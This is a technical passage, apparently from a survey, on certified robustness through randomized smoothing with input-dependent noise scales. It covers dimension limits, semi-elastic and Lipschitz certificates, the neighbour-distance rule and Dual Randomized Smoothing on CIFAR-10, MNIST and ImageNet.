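The column for 0.99993 is the best case with 100,000 noisy copies, when all of them get the same label. Even then, σ cannot fall by more than about 5% on CIFAR-10. The bound from Súkeník and colleagues, which they describe as very tight, is somewhat looser than the limits in the exact row. At p_A = 0.99, it allows a fall of 3.9%, while the true limit is 3.0%. The limit on increases in σ is nearly the same. At p_A = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, a certificate is also impossible if σ₁ is more than 3.0% above σ₀.

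The limit tightens with dimension in the same way even when the runner-up's share is estimated separately. The separate estimate replaces 1 − p_A in the formulas with a smaller number, which helps most when there are many classes, but there is no reason for the runner-up's share to shrink as images get larger.

The thresholds are hard to meet for methods that search for σ separately at each image. Among the 16 candidate noise levels of *Insta-RS*, the two closest have a ratio of √15/4, about 0.968. On ImageNet these two levels are too far apart at any p_A in the table, so a certificate would require the search to pick the same candidate everywhere in the ball. On CIFAR-10 they are too far apart unless p_A is above roughly 0.99.

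Súkeník and colleagues call this limit a "curse of dimensionality", but other papers on smoothing use that phrase for a different problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), for example, starts from a bound that applies even when the noise is the same for every image. The certified radius can't exceed about 5/√N times the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√N, so the radius can't exceed about 5σ, which is higher than the limit that sampling already imposes. Varying σ creates a separate difficulty, which appears before the attacker has changed the image.

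### How a change in σ reduces the radius

Staying above the threshold in the table is necessary for a certificate but doesn't guarantee a useful one, because the certified radius is zero at the threshold.

In many dimensions a simple approximation shows how the radius depends on the change in σ. Two nearly independent quantities distinguish the clouds, namely the position along δ and the length of the noise. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ shifts the first by ‖δ‖/σ₀ standard deviations. Changing σ by a fraction h shifts the second by h√(2N) standard deviations. The two shifts combine like the sides of a right triangle, and x₁ is safe roughly when

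(‖δ‖/σ₀)² + 2Nh² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

This reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues when h = 0, and when δ = 0 it gives the largest possible change in σ, about Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2N).

Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999. A constant σ of 0.5 is more than enough for a certified radius of 1, since the formula gives 1.55. If σ varies, the table requires that no image within distance 1 use a σ below 0.953 × 0.5. By the approximation, the real requirement at distance 1 is stricter, about 0.970 × 0.5. The radius falls slowly at first and then quickly:

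| Change in σ | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.71 | none |

A 1% change in the noise level has the same effect on the left side of the inequality as moving a CIFAR-10 image by 0.78σ₀, or a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image by 5.5σ₀. No certificate from 100,000 noisy copies reaches beyond 3.8σ₀, so a 1% change anywhere in the ball is too large to certify an ImageNet image.

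The approximation also suggests that varying σ cannot increase the certified radius at a given image, and Súkeník and colleagues prove that this holds exactly. For given values of σ₀ and p_A at x₀, no noise-scale function σ(x) yields a larger certified radius than σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A), the radius for constant noise.

The proof uses the flat classifier from the constant-noise case, which returns B beyond a plane at distance σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x₀. If x₁ is beyond the plane, more than half of its noisy copies are too, whatever σ₁ is, because the noise is symmetric. Smoothing the flat classifier therefore gives B at x₁. The worst-case ball gives B at least as much probability there as the flat classifier does, so the certified radius cannot exceed σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A).

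Varying the noise can still help, because the theorem compares certificates with the same σ₀, whereas a noise-scale function is meant to give each image a different σ₀. Suppose that an image lies far from the decision boundary and that all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. With σ = 0.25 everywhere, its certified radius is 0.95. Constant noise at σ = 0.30 would certify 1.14. If the noise-scale function gives the image σ₀ = 0.30 and σ changes by 1% within the ball, the radius is 1.12, which is still larger than 0.95. The difficulty is reaching 0.30. At a rate of 1% per 1.12 units of pixel distance, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.30 takes about 20 units, so only images that are far apart can have noise scales that differ this much.

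### Larger images leave less room for variation

The pixel distance between the same two photographs also grows with resolution, in proportion to √N, because the squared differences are summed over more values. This gives σ more distance over which to change, which might make up for the stricter limit.

According to Súkeník and colleagues, σ has to grow with the dimension N. Distances between typical images and distances from images to the decision boundary both increase roughly as √N. The largest radius that sampling can certify is a fixed multiple of σ, so σ has to increase at the same rate to certify a constant fraction of the distance to the boundary. Two typical images are therefore the same number of certified radii apart at every resolution. But the change in σ that a proof allows within one radius shrinks as 1/√N, so the total permitted difference between the two images shrinks as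 1/√N too. Because the distance between them also grows as √N, the permitted rate of change per unit of pixel distance shrinks as 1/N.

For example, suppose the noise scales of two CIFAR-10 images can differ by 20%. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many dimensions, so the permitted difference is about seven times smaller, or 2.9%.

Súkeník and colleagues present this argument as a sketch. It assumes that a straight line between two images crosses the decision boundary about as often at high resolution as at low, which they did not measure. It also uses the bound for δ = 0, which permits too large a difference for a ball of any useful size. A stricter bound would permit smaller differences, but by the approximation above it would still shrink as 1/√N.

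The 1/√N scaling agrees with a general result in statistics. In *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) studied the largest difference in probability that two normal distributions can assign to the same region. For distributions with the same centre and scales σ₀ and σ₁, they prove that this difference is between 1/100 and 3/2 times min(1, √N × |σ₁²/σ₀² − 1|). The points where a base classifier returns A form one such region, so if the relative change in σ is much smaller than 1/√N, the probability of returning A can change only slightly for any classifier. The constants are too loose to give practical thresholds, but the upper and lower bounds together confirm that 1/√N is the right order.

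### Two other derivations

The limit might have come from Cohen and colleagues' proof method, so Súkeník and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older kind of certificate based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. Running the two clouds of noisy copies through a classifier cannot increase the divergence between them. If that divergence is small enough, the most common class must be the same for both.

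The noise on different pixel values is independent, so the divergence between the clouds is a sum over all N dimensions. For order α (the parameter that selects one measure from the family) it equals

α‖δ‖²/(2s²) + (N/(1 − α)) log(s/(σ₁^(1−α) σ₀^α)), where s² = (1 − α)σ₁² + ασ₀².

If the two scales are equal, the second term is zero and the first does not depend on N. If they differ, the second term is positive and proportional to N, even for δ = 0. In high dimensions it soon exceeds the largest divergence the certificate allows. This derivation is weaker evidence than the first, because the Rényi method gives smaller radii than the Neyman–Pearson method even with constant noise, and the failure of a looser method is little evidence that a tighter one would fail. But it does show that dimension matters because every pixel value adds the same small amount of evidence about σ.

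*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) gave an independent argument a year earlier. It proposed a training method for smoothed classifiers and explained in an appendix why it did not vary the noise instead. The appendix proves a theorem that covers Gaussian noise and any other noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, with a mean of zero and a finite fourth moment (which excludes noise with very frequent extreme values). If the noise scales at two nearby images differ by any fixed amount, the worst-case share of votes that the original class keeps at the second image is at most C/N for some constant C.

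The worst-case classifier returns the original class only within a shell, rather than a ball, of points at a typical distance for the first noise scale. The shell is just thick enough to hold a share p_A of the samples drawn at that scale. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, the shell's relative thickness shrinks as 1/√N. Samples drawn at the second noise scale have lengths that cluster around a different value, so once the dimension N is large enough, almost all of them miss the shell and the original class loses nearly all its votes.

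C/N is a weak limit for images of ordinary size, because C can be very large. For Gaussian noise, a 5% fall in σ and p_A = 0.99, the proof needs a C of at least 84,000. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, C/N is then about 27, which doesn't restrict a share of votes. At ImageNet size it is about 0.56, which is still too high to guarantee that the class loses its majority. The chi-squared calculation is much sharper and already rules out a certificate for this change on CIFAR-10. *SmoothMix* is more general and shows that switching to another common noise distribution would not avoid the problem. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the noise scale has to be almost constant within the region one wants to certify.

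Later papers sometimes state the requirement more strictly. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that smoothing requires the same noise distribution at x and x + δ. The standard radius formula does require this, but the analysis with two noise scales shows that a certificate can still hold when the scales differ slightly.

### A worst case known only through its vote

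These limits apply when all we know about the base classifier is p_A, the top class's share of votes at one image and one noise scale. The ball classifier fits that measurement, so the proof has to allow for it, but real networks are unlikely to resemble it. The ball classifier switches from 99% of votes for one class to 95% for the other when σ falls from 0.5 to 0.475. By contrast, when *Insta-RS* let σ range between 0.25 and 1 on a single trained network, the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images fell by about nine percentage points. That experiment did not look for worst cases, but it gives no sign that the network's answers depend heavily on the exact length of the noise. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can prove from p_A, and a smoothed classifier with strongly varying noise may well be more stable than its certificate guarantees.

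More measurements might exclude the unrealistic classifiers. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a certificate as covering every classifier that matches the measured local information, so additional measurements leave fewer classifiers to guard against and can enlarge the certified region. The usual certificates measure only the vote at x, but one could also estimate how fast the vote changes as the image changes.

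With constant noise, this extra information has brought mixed results. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derived the best certificate that uses both the vote and its gradient, and found only modest improvements. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the vote under a second noise distribution, and proved that the certified radius can then grow as √N under mild assumptions about the base classifier.

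A second measurement of this kind would rule out the ball classifier in the example, because its vote at σ = 0.475 is so different from its vote at 0.5. These results assume one fixed smoothing distribution for all images, so they don't show whether a second measurement would also allow σ to vary more. A proof would have to rule out every other classifier that fits both measurements but changes its answer at some other σ.

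If p_A remains the only measurement, σ must either change slowly enough to stay within the limit or stay constant inside each certified ball. Sun and colleagues chose constant noise within each ball, and describe slowly changing noise as "severely limited" in how far it can adapt to the image.

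## Certificates for noise that changes slowly

A noise-scale function that changes slowly enough can still have a valid certificate. Súkeník and colleagues derived one alongside the dimension limit. It covers the deployed classifier, which recomputes σ for every image. They also proposed a rule that sets σ(x) from the distances to nearby training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the rule extended the certified radii a little when σ was small, but a constant σ equal to the rule's average did equally well.

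### Testing the two extremes

The certificate requires a bound on how fast the noise scale σ changes. The function σ(x) has semi-elasticity r if its logarithm changes by at most r per unit of pixel distance. At distance R from an image with noise scale σ₀, the noise scale is then between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). With r = 0.01, σ can change by about 1% per unit of distance.

A program would have to check every altered image in the ball with its own noise scale. Súkeník and colleagues prove that two checks at each distance are enough, one for the smallest possible σ and one for the largest, because if an intermediate σ breaks the certificate, the extreme value on the same side of σ₀ breaks it too. If the altered image uses a σ smaller than σ₀ and the worst-case ball contains more than half of its noisy copies, the altered image itself must lie inside that worst-case ball. Reducing σ further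 puts more copies inside it, so the rival class keeps its majority. A similar argument applies when σ is larger than σ₀.

The certification has these steps:

1. Compute σ₀ = σ(x) and estimate p_A with 100,000 noisy copies, as with constant noise.
2. Pick a distance R and compute σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR).
3. For each of the two values, use the non-central chi-squared distribution to compute the largest share of votes a rival class could get at distance R.
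4. If both shares are below one half, R passes. The certified radius is the largest R that passes.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with about 15 for constant noise. The main practical difficulty is numerical, because when σ₀ and σ₁ are almost equal, the centre of the worst-case ball is extremely far away and the inputs to the chi-squared functions are enormous. The program avoids this by using a slightly larger change in σ than necessary, at least 0.27% for a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99. This is safe because a more extreme σ can only shrink the radius. These problems remained unsolved for ImageNet.

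The right-triangle approximation for high dimensions shows what the variation costs. Replacing the fractional change in σ by rR and solving for R gives

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2Nr²σ₀²).

The numerator is the radius for constant noise. The denominator depends on the product of r and σ₀, so the same r costs more at a larger noise scale. For the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the formula gives these reductions in the radius:

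| | σ₀ = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 7% | 21% |
| r = 0.02 | 1.7% | 7% | 21% | 46% |

### The neighbour-distance rule

The certificate works for any function σ(x) with a known r. Ideally, the function is also deterministic, and it should be small near the decision boundary and large far from it. Súkeník and colleagues chose

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m)),

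where d(x) is the neighbour distance, the average pixel distance from x to its k nearest training images.

An image whose neighbour distance d(x) equals m gets the base noise scale σ_b, and each additional unit of distance multiplies σ by e^r. The experiments used k = 20 neighbours to compute d(x). With very few neighbours, d(x) would depend too much on chance, and with very many it would hardly differ between images. The value of m was 5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST, close to the smallest neighbour distances in the data, so almost every image gets at least σ_b. With r = 0.01, the average CIFAR-10 image gets a σ about 5% above σ_b, which implies an average neighbour distance of about 10.

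The rule assumes that isolated images lie far from the boundary, unless the network has overfitted to them. Dense clusters of training images strongly influence the network's weights, so the boundary is more likely to pass close to them and follow their shape. This is an intuition about trained networks. If it is wrong, the certified radii remain valid, but the larger noise goes to the wrong images.

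The semi-elasticity of the rule follows from the triangle inequality. If x moves by a distance t, its distance to any training image changes by at most t, and so does its average distance to any fixed k of them. The k nearest images may change as x moves, but d(x) doesn't jump when they do, because a training image enters the group only when it is as close as the one it replaces. So d(x) changes by at most t, and the logarithm of σ(x) by at most rt.

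Unlike the methods that store certified balls, this rule gives the same result for an image whatever images came before it. However, it requires the training set to be available wherever the classifier runs.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Súkeník and colleagues compared the rule with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, setting σ_b to the same values and r to 0.01 or 0.02. For the rule, they trained the networks with constant noise close to the average of σ(x). The rule gave higher certified accuracy at 0.12 and 0.25, mostly because some images had certificates beyond the ceiling for constant noise. At 0.50 it was generally worse.

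The approximation reproduces this pattern for r = 0.01. At σ_b = 0.12, an average CIFAR-10 image gets σ = 0.126, and the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 noisy copies rises from 0.457 to 0.478. At σ_b = 0.25, it rises from 0.95 to 0.98. At σ_b = 0.50, it falls from 1.90 to 1.85, because the loss from a changing σ exceeds the gain from a 5% larger one. Súkeník and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. When σ is near 0.12, the certified radii are below 0.5, and σ can change by only half a per cent over that distance. When σ is near 0.50, the radii are about four times as large, so σ can change more.

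The rule raises the average noise scale, so a fair comparison also needs a constant σ raised by the same amount. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for r = 0.01, averaged over eight training runs. The numbers in brackets are the standard deviations of the ten class accuracies, in percentage points, so a smaller number means accuracy varies less between classes.

| | σ = 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
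|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ | 85.1 (7.6) | 79.2 (9.7) | 67.4 (12.2) |
| Neighbour-distance rule | 85.2 (7.6) | 78.0 (9.9) | 67.3 (12.0) |
| Constant σ, raised by about 5% | 85.3 (7.6) | 78.0 (10.1) | 67.3 (12.3) |

The rule made no significant difference to accuracy or to the balance between classes. On MNIST, all three methods had accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of one another. Small effects would have been hard to detect on CIFAR-10, because accuracy at σ = 0.50 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that measuring that accuracy to within 0.1 points would take roughly 400 runs.

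The raised constant also matched the rule in certified accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues report that the rule did not outperform it even at σ_b = 0.12, where the rule had looked strongest. Most of the gain over the original constant therefore came from using more noise overall, which a user could do by simply raising the constant. The rule may still make the drop at the ceiling slightly less abrupt. For example, a CIFAR-10 image with a neighbour distance of 15 gets σ = 0.133 and can have a radius of up to 0.50, while the raised constant allows at most 0.48.

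They also tried the rule on networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained with constant noise at σ_b. At σ_b = 0.50 and r = 0.01, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.9% and the spread between classes grew from 13.1 to 14.2 points. These networks were trained with less noise than the rule used at test time, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy.

The dimension limit does not apply to training, because the certificate holds for any base classifier. Súkeník and colleagues therefore also trained networks with input-dependent noise, at rates up to 0.1. With a training rate of 0.04 and σ_b = 0.25, the spread between classes fell from 10.7 to 8.1 points and certified accuracy at large radii improved, although ordinary accuracy fell somewhat. But that rate also raises the average training noise by about 22%. They compared input-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average only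 at a training rate of 0.01, where constant noise did about as well or better on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much of the improvement at 0.04 came from varying the noise.

### Toy data that suits the rule

The rule worked better on artificial data in 2 to 400 dimensions, which Súkeník and colleagues designed to suit it. One class occupies a narrow cone with its tip at the origin, and the other surrounds it. Both are densest near the origin, where the cone is thinnest and every point is close to the boundary. Points farther out have more distant neighbours and are usually farther from the boundary, so a point's distance from its neighbours is a good guide to its distance from the boundary. The cone also shrinks quickly under heavy noise, so a large constant σ is especially harmful.

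| Dimensions | Constant σ | σ_b | r | Accuracy with constant σ | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 0.005 | 62.3% | 62.3% |

In these runs, σ_b was below the constant σ, and the rule improved both the certified radii and the accuracy, except in the highest dimension, where accuracy was unchanged. In the runs with σ_b equal to the constant σ, in 2 and 60 dimensions, accuracy stayed the same and the radii grew. The accuracy gains are small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 points, so the rule classified four to eight more points correctly in each of the first five rows.

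The experiment shows that a slowly changing σ can help when the rule matches the shape of the data. It also shows that σ has to change much more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. Between 2 and 400 dimensions, r fell by a factor of 40, and CIFAR-10 images have nearly eight times as many dimensions as the 400-dimensional data. Pixel distance may be a poor guide for images, as Súkeník and colleagues suspect, but the limit on r would restrict any rule, however well it estimated the boundary distance.

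### How far the noise scale can range

The limit on r also restricts the total range of σ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, CIFAR-10 images lie in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Its longest diagonal, from the all-black image to the all-white one, has length √3072, or about 55.4. With r = 0.01, the noise scales of any two images can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^0.554, or about 1.74. With r = 0.02, the maximum factor is about 3.0.

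The noise scales that Cohen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 run from 0.12 to 1.00, a factor of 8.3. An ideal rule might use the whole range. With r = 0.01, a rule that starts at 0.12 cannot go above 0.21 anywhere in the cube. The neighbour-distance rule covers even less. It would double σ_b only for an image with a neighbour distance of about 74, which is longer than the cube's diagonal.

For the noise scale to vary by a factor of 8.3 along the diagonal, r must be at least 0.038. By the approximation, an image with σ₀ = 1 would then lose 68% of its certified radius. No CIFAR-10 image could get a radius above about 1.27 at any noise scale, whereas constant noise at σ = 1 allows 3.8, so the extra noise would bring almost none of its intended benefit. Real photographs lie closer together than the all-black and all-white images do, so r would have to be even larger for the noise scale to vary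 that much between them.

### Shifting the noise towards a class

Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, changed the centre of the noise instead of relying only on its scale. They noticed that noise with mean zero cannot improve a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a score aᵀx + b and returns one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones. Adding zero-mean noise leaves the average score unchanged, whatever σ(x) is, so moving the decision boundary requires noise with a non-zero mean.

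For an image whose true class is positive, the mean should push the score up, and for a negative one it should push the score down. The true class is unknown at test time, so Anderson and Sojoudi use the class of the nearest training image. For protection in pixel distance, the new score is

aᵀx + b + αy‖a‖,

where y is +1 or −1 according to the neighbour's class, and α is the length of the shift. With α = 0 this is the base classifier. As α grows, the result approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier.

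The certified radius is the distance to the shifted boundary or the distance the image can move before its nearest training image is one of the opposite class, whichever is smaller. When the base classifier agrees with the class of the nearest training image and no training image of the other class is close, the radius grows by exactly α. When the two disagree, the radius may shrink.

This method avoids the dimension limit, but it hardly counts as randomized smoothing. Only the mean of the noise affects the score, so noise with no randomness, which just moves the image a fixed distance, is among the best choices. The program therefore needs no sampling. For a non-linear network, the method replaces ‖a‖ with the length of the network's gradient at x, and the certificate also needs a bound on how fast that gradient changes. Ordinary smoothing doesn't need such a bound, which is hard to compute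 tightly for large networks.

The certificates also cover only two classes. On MNIST, Anderson and Sojoudi separated the digit eight from all other digits, with just ten stored training images to provide the neighbours. As the attacks grew larger, their classifier lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.05. But the attacks targeted the base network rather than the modified classifier, which Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge may partly explain the result. A certified radius would not have this weakness. They plotted certified radii for an artificial spiral-shaped data set, where both the average radius and the accuracy rose.

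### A network that outputs the noise scale

The neighbour-distance rule has a fixed form, and its only connection to the classifier is the assumption about dense clusters. *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* (Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, 2025) replaces the rule with a small neural network that takes the image and outputs σ. Training can then adjust σ(x) to maximize the certified radii, and the classifier no longer has to store training images.

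The certificate requires σ(x) to change by at most ℓ per unit of pixel distance, so ℓ is a Lipschitz constant of the network that outputs σ(x). Rescaling that network's weights during training enforces this limit. Its last layer adds a fixed σ_min, which keeps σ from falling below that value. A small adjustment keeps each of the base network's class probabilities between p_min and 1 − p_min.

With E_A and E_B again standing for the top two class probabilities averaged over the noise, the certified radius is

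R = (Φ⁻¹(E_A) − Φ⁻¹(E_B)) / (2L), where L = (1 + 2ℓD) / σ_min.

D depends only on p_min and the number of dimensions N. It equals εf(ε)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_min)), where φ is the standard normal density, f is the density of the chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, and ε is the value that a variable with this chi-squared distribution exceeds with probability p_min. If σ is constant, ℓ is zero and the formula becomes the usual one with σ = σ_min.

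The proof bounds how fast E_A can change as the image moves. Moving the image shifts the centre of the noise and changes its scale. The worst classifier for the shift has a flat boundary, and the worst for the change of scale has a spherical boundary, as in the earlier analysis with two noise scales. Bergstrom and colleagues bound the two effects separately and add them. For one step, they rely on a numerical plot to confirm that D is large enough to cover every probability in the permitted range.

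They tested the method on MNIST with a two-layer base network and 1,000 noisy copies per image, and compared it with constant noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They report that their classifier matched the accuracy of the smaller noise scales at small radii and the certified accuracy of σ = 1 at large radii. It took almost the same time per image as constant noise, about 9.3 milliseconds.

These results do not fit the stated settings, which are N = 784, p_min = 10⁻⁷, ℓ = 0.5 and σ_min = 0.65. When N is large, D is close to √(N/2), which is 19.8 here. An exact calculation gives between 21 and 22, so L is about 35. Since no probability can exceed 1 − 10⁻⁷, the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ terms is at most 10.4. No image can therefore have a certified radius above 0.15, but the published plot runs to a radius of 3.

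A tighter proof would not remove the discrepancy. With σ_min = 0.65, a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 allows σ to change by up to 77% per unit of distance, while the neighbour-distance rule allowed 1% or 2%. At the 77% rate, the semi-elastic certificate would also give a radius about one-twentieth of the constant-noise radius.

The trained network may have had a Lipschitz constant much smaller than the upper limit of 0.5. Training rewarded large certified radii and penalised large weights, and both would favour a nearly constant σ if the program computed L from the actual weights. A radius of 1 is possible only if ℓ is below about 0.055, and a radius of 3 only if ℓ is below about 0.003. In the second case, σ could vary by at most 0.08 across the MNIST cube, whose diagonal is 28, so the noise would be practically constant at a value between 0.65 and 0.73. Bergstrom and colleagues do not report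 the trained network's constant, so the plotted radii may be wrong.

If σ was nearly constant, the natural comparison is constant noise at σ = 0.65, which lies between two of the tested values and might well combine their advantages in the same way. The experiment did not include this comparison, so it is weak evidence that varying σ helped.

Even with a well-chosen ℓ, the certificate would have another drawback, because its formula contains σ_min rather than the noise scale at the image. Giving an image more noise therefore does not directly raise its certified radius, and usually lowers it, because heavier noise tends to bring the class probabilities closer together. The ceiling on the radius is also the same for every image, and never higher than with constant noise at σ_min. The semi-elastic certificate uses σ₀, so larger noise can raise its ceiling.

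In both certificates, the loss comes from changes in σ inside the certified ball. Sun and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping σ constant within each ball. They prove that smoothing then remains valid, however much σ differs between distant images.

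## Noise that is constant within regions

A noise-scale function can also be constant within each region of the input space and change only at the boundaries. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues built a classifier of this kind that uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, with a proof that the choice is stable. At most radii, it certified more images than the best earlier method for varying the noise. On CIFAR-10, however, a single σ of 0.5 did better at every radius they list up to 1.25.

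### Why σ may jump between regions

Let x be the image to certify, σ₀ its noise scale and R_c = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) the usual certified radius for that noise scale. Suppose σ equals σ₀ at every point within a distance R_σ of x. The theorem of Sun and colleagues states that the deployed classifier, which recomputes σ for each image, gives the same answer everywhere within

R = min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof is short. Take an altered image x′ at a distance below both radii. Because x′ is closer than R_σ, the system picks σ₀ for it. Because x′ is closer than R_c, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues for constant noise says that x and x′ get the same class under σ₀. In the earlier notation,

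g(x′, σ(x′)) = g(x′, σ₀) = g(x, σ₀).

This argument does not depend on σ outside the ball, so the next region may use four times as much noise. With slowly changing noise at r = 0.01, σ would need about 139 units of pixel distance to rise from 0.25 to 1, which is two and a half times the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube. With a step function, the jump has no minimum distance, though two balls with different noise scales cannot overlap.

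A program estimates both radii by sampling, and either estimate can be wrong. If R_c is too large with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most α + β, even if the two estimates share noise samples. Splitting the usual failure probability of 0.001 between the two estimates barely reduces the radius. For example, with σ = 1, 100,000 noisy copies and 99% of the votes for one class, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

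### Whether the proof or the constancy avoids the dimension limit

Sun and colleagues give a longer proof for the version without sampling error, using a result that Salman and colleagues published in 2019. For a fixed σ, let p(x) be the share of votes for one particular class. Then σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is a Lipschitz function that changes by at most 1 per unit of pixel distance. For the winning class, this function equals R_c at x and reaches zero where the class's share is one half, so the class keeps its majority up to distance R_c.

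Sun and colleagues say they can avoid the dimension limit "by leveraging a proof based on Lipschitz continuity", whereas Súkeník and colleagues had used the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Keeping σ constant within each region avoids the limit. The Lipschitz bound holds for one noise scale at a time and does not relate the vote at σ = 0.5 to the vote at σ = 0.475, so this proof would fail if σ changed inside the ball. No other proof could replace it, because the ball classifier from the earlier analysis changes its answer between those two noise scales, and any certificate based on p_A alone would be false for that classifier. When the noise is constant, the Neyman–Pearson argument gives the full radius. Sun and colleagues' proof of the version with sampling error needs only the short argument above.

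The system overcomes the limit by also measuring how stable the choice of σ is around the image. The drawback is that R_σ can be smaller than R_c.

### The two stages

Sun and colleagues call their system Dual Randomized Smoothing, a name that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* had already used for a different method. It certifies an image as follows:

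1. Add noise with a fixed scale σ_e to many copies of the image. A network called the variance estimator assigns each copy one value from a short list of noise scales.
2. Take the value with the most votes as σ₀, and compute R_σ from the vote, exactly as for an ordinary smoothed classifier.
3. Add noise with scale σ₀ to new copies, classify them and compute R_c.
4. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii.

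The list was 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10, and 0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet. Both stages use denoised smoothing with a diffusion model.

The estimator's noise scale σ_e was 1.0, the largest value on the list. With 10,000 noisy copies, sampling limits R_σ to about 3.2σ_e. If σ_e were 0.25, no image could have a final radius above 0.8, even one assigned to σ = 1. But with a large σ_e, the estimator has to assign σ from heavily noised copies, even for images that are recognisable only under light noise.

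In an invented example, a classifier labels 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship at each of three noise scales. It labels all of them "ship" at σ = 0.25, 9,900 at σ = 0.5, and 7,000 at σ = 1. Fixed noise at these scales would certify radii of 0.80, 1.11 and 0.48, so σ = 0.5 is the best choice.

In the first stage, suppose the estimator picks σ = 0.5 for 8,600 of its 10,000 copies. With a failure probability of 0.0005 allowed per stage, the lower bound on the estimator's top share is about 0.848, which gives R_σ = 1.03. In the second stage, the 9,900 votes for "ship" give R_c = 1.10. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 1.03. If an attacker moves the image by 1.06, "ship" would still win the vote at σ = 0.5, but the system might no longer choose σ = 0.5.

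Now suppose the photograph lies near the boundary of its region and only 5,500 copies vote for 0.5. R_σ and the final radius are then both 0.08, although R_c is still 1.10. With 5,100 votes, the lower bound drops below one half and the first stage abstains. An image near a boundary between noise scales can therefore lose its certificate even when it is far from any class boundary.

### Learning σ from certification results

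The estimator is useful only if the best σ differs between images, as it does on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues measured this with one pretrained classifier and eight noise scales from 0.125 to 1.0.

Jeong and Shin (2023) found in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that the best σ also depends on the class. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they raised σ until the correct class lost its majority. Ships tolerated much more noise than most other classes. Jeong and Shin think this may be because ships appear against distinctive backgrounds, such as the sea.

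To make training labels, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every noise scale on the list and label it with the σ that gave the largest radius. They discard images that get no certificate at any σ. Labeling takes more compute than any other part of training. It took 6 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and about 5,400 for ImageNet, even with only 100 noisy copies per image at each noise scale. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies made little difference to the results, and using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images worked nearly as well as using all of them.

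Choosing the wrong σ reduces the radius of some images more than others. In an example from Sun and colleagues, one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise scales, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They therefore give each noise scale a target weight proportional to e^R, where R is the radius at that scale. The weights are 14%, 71% and 14% for the first image and 32%, 36% and 32% for the second, so a mistake on the second matters little. Training with these weights made the estimator pick the best σ less often, but fewer images lost a large part of their radius.

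A further training term rewards the estimator for giving the same output on different noisy copies. This term increases R_σ but makes the choice of σ somewhat less accurate. Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on images, adding noise to each at the scale the estimator chose for it.

The estimator learns from the certificates which images can tolerate more noise. Unlike the neighbour-distance rule, it never compares two images. Pixel distance serves only as the unit of the certified radius.

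### A cascade from large noise to small

Jeong and Shin had proposed a simpler way to choose σ, without an estimator. Their cascade starts with the largest σ on the list. If one class gets more than half the votes, the cascade returns that class. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ. It abstains if no class has a majority even at the smallest σ.

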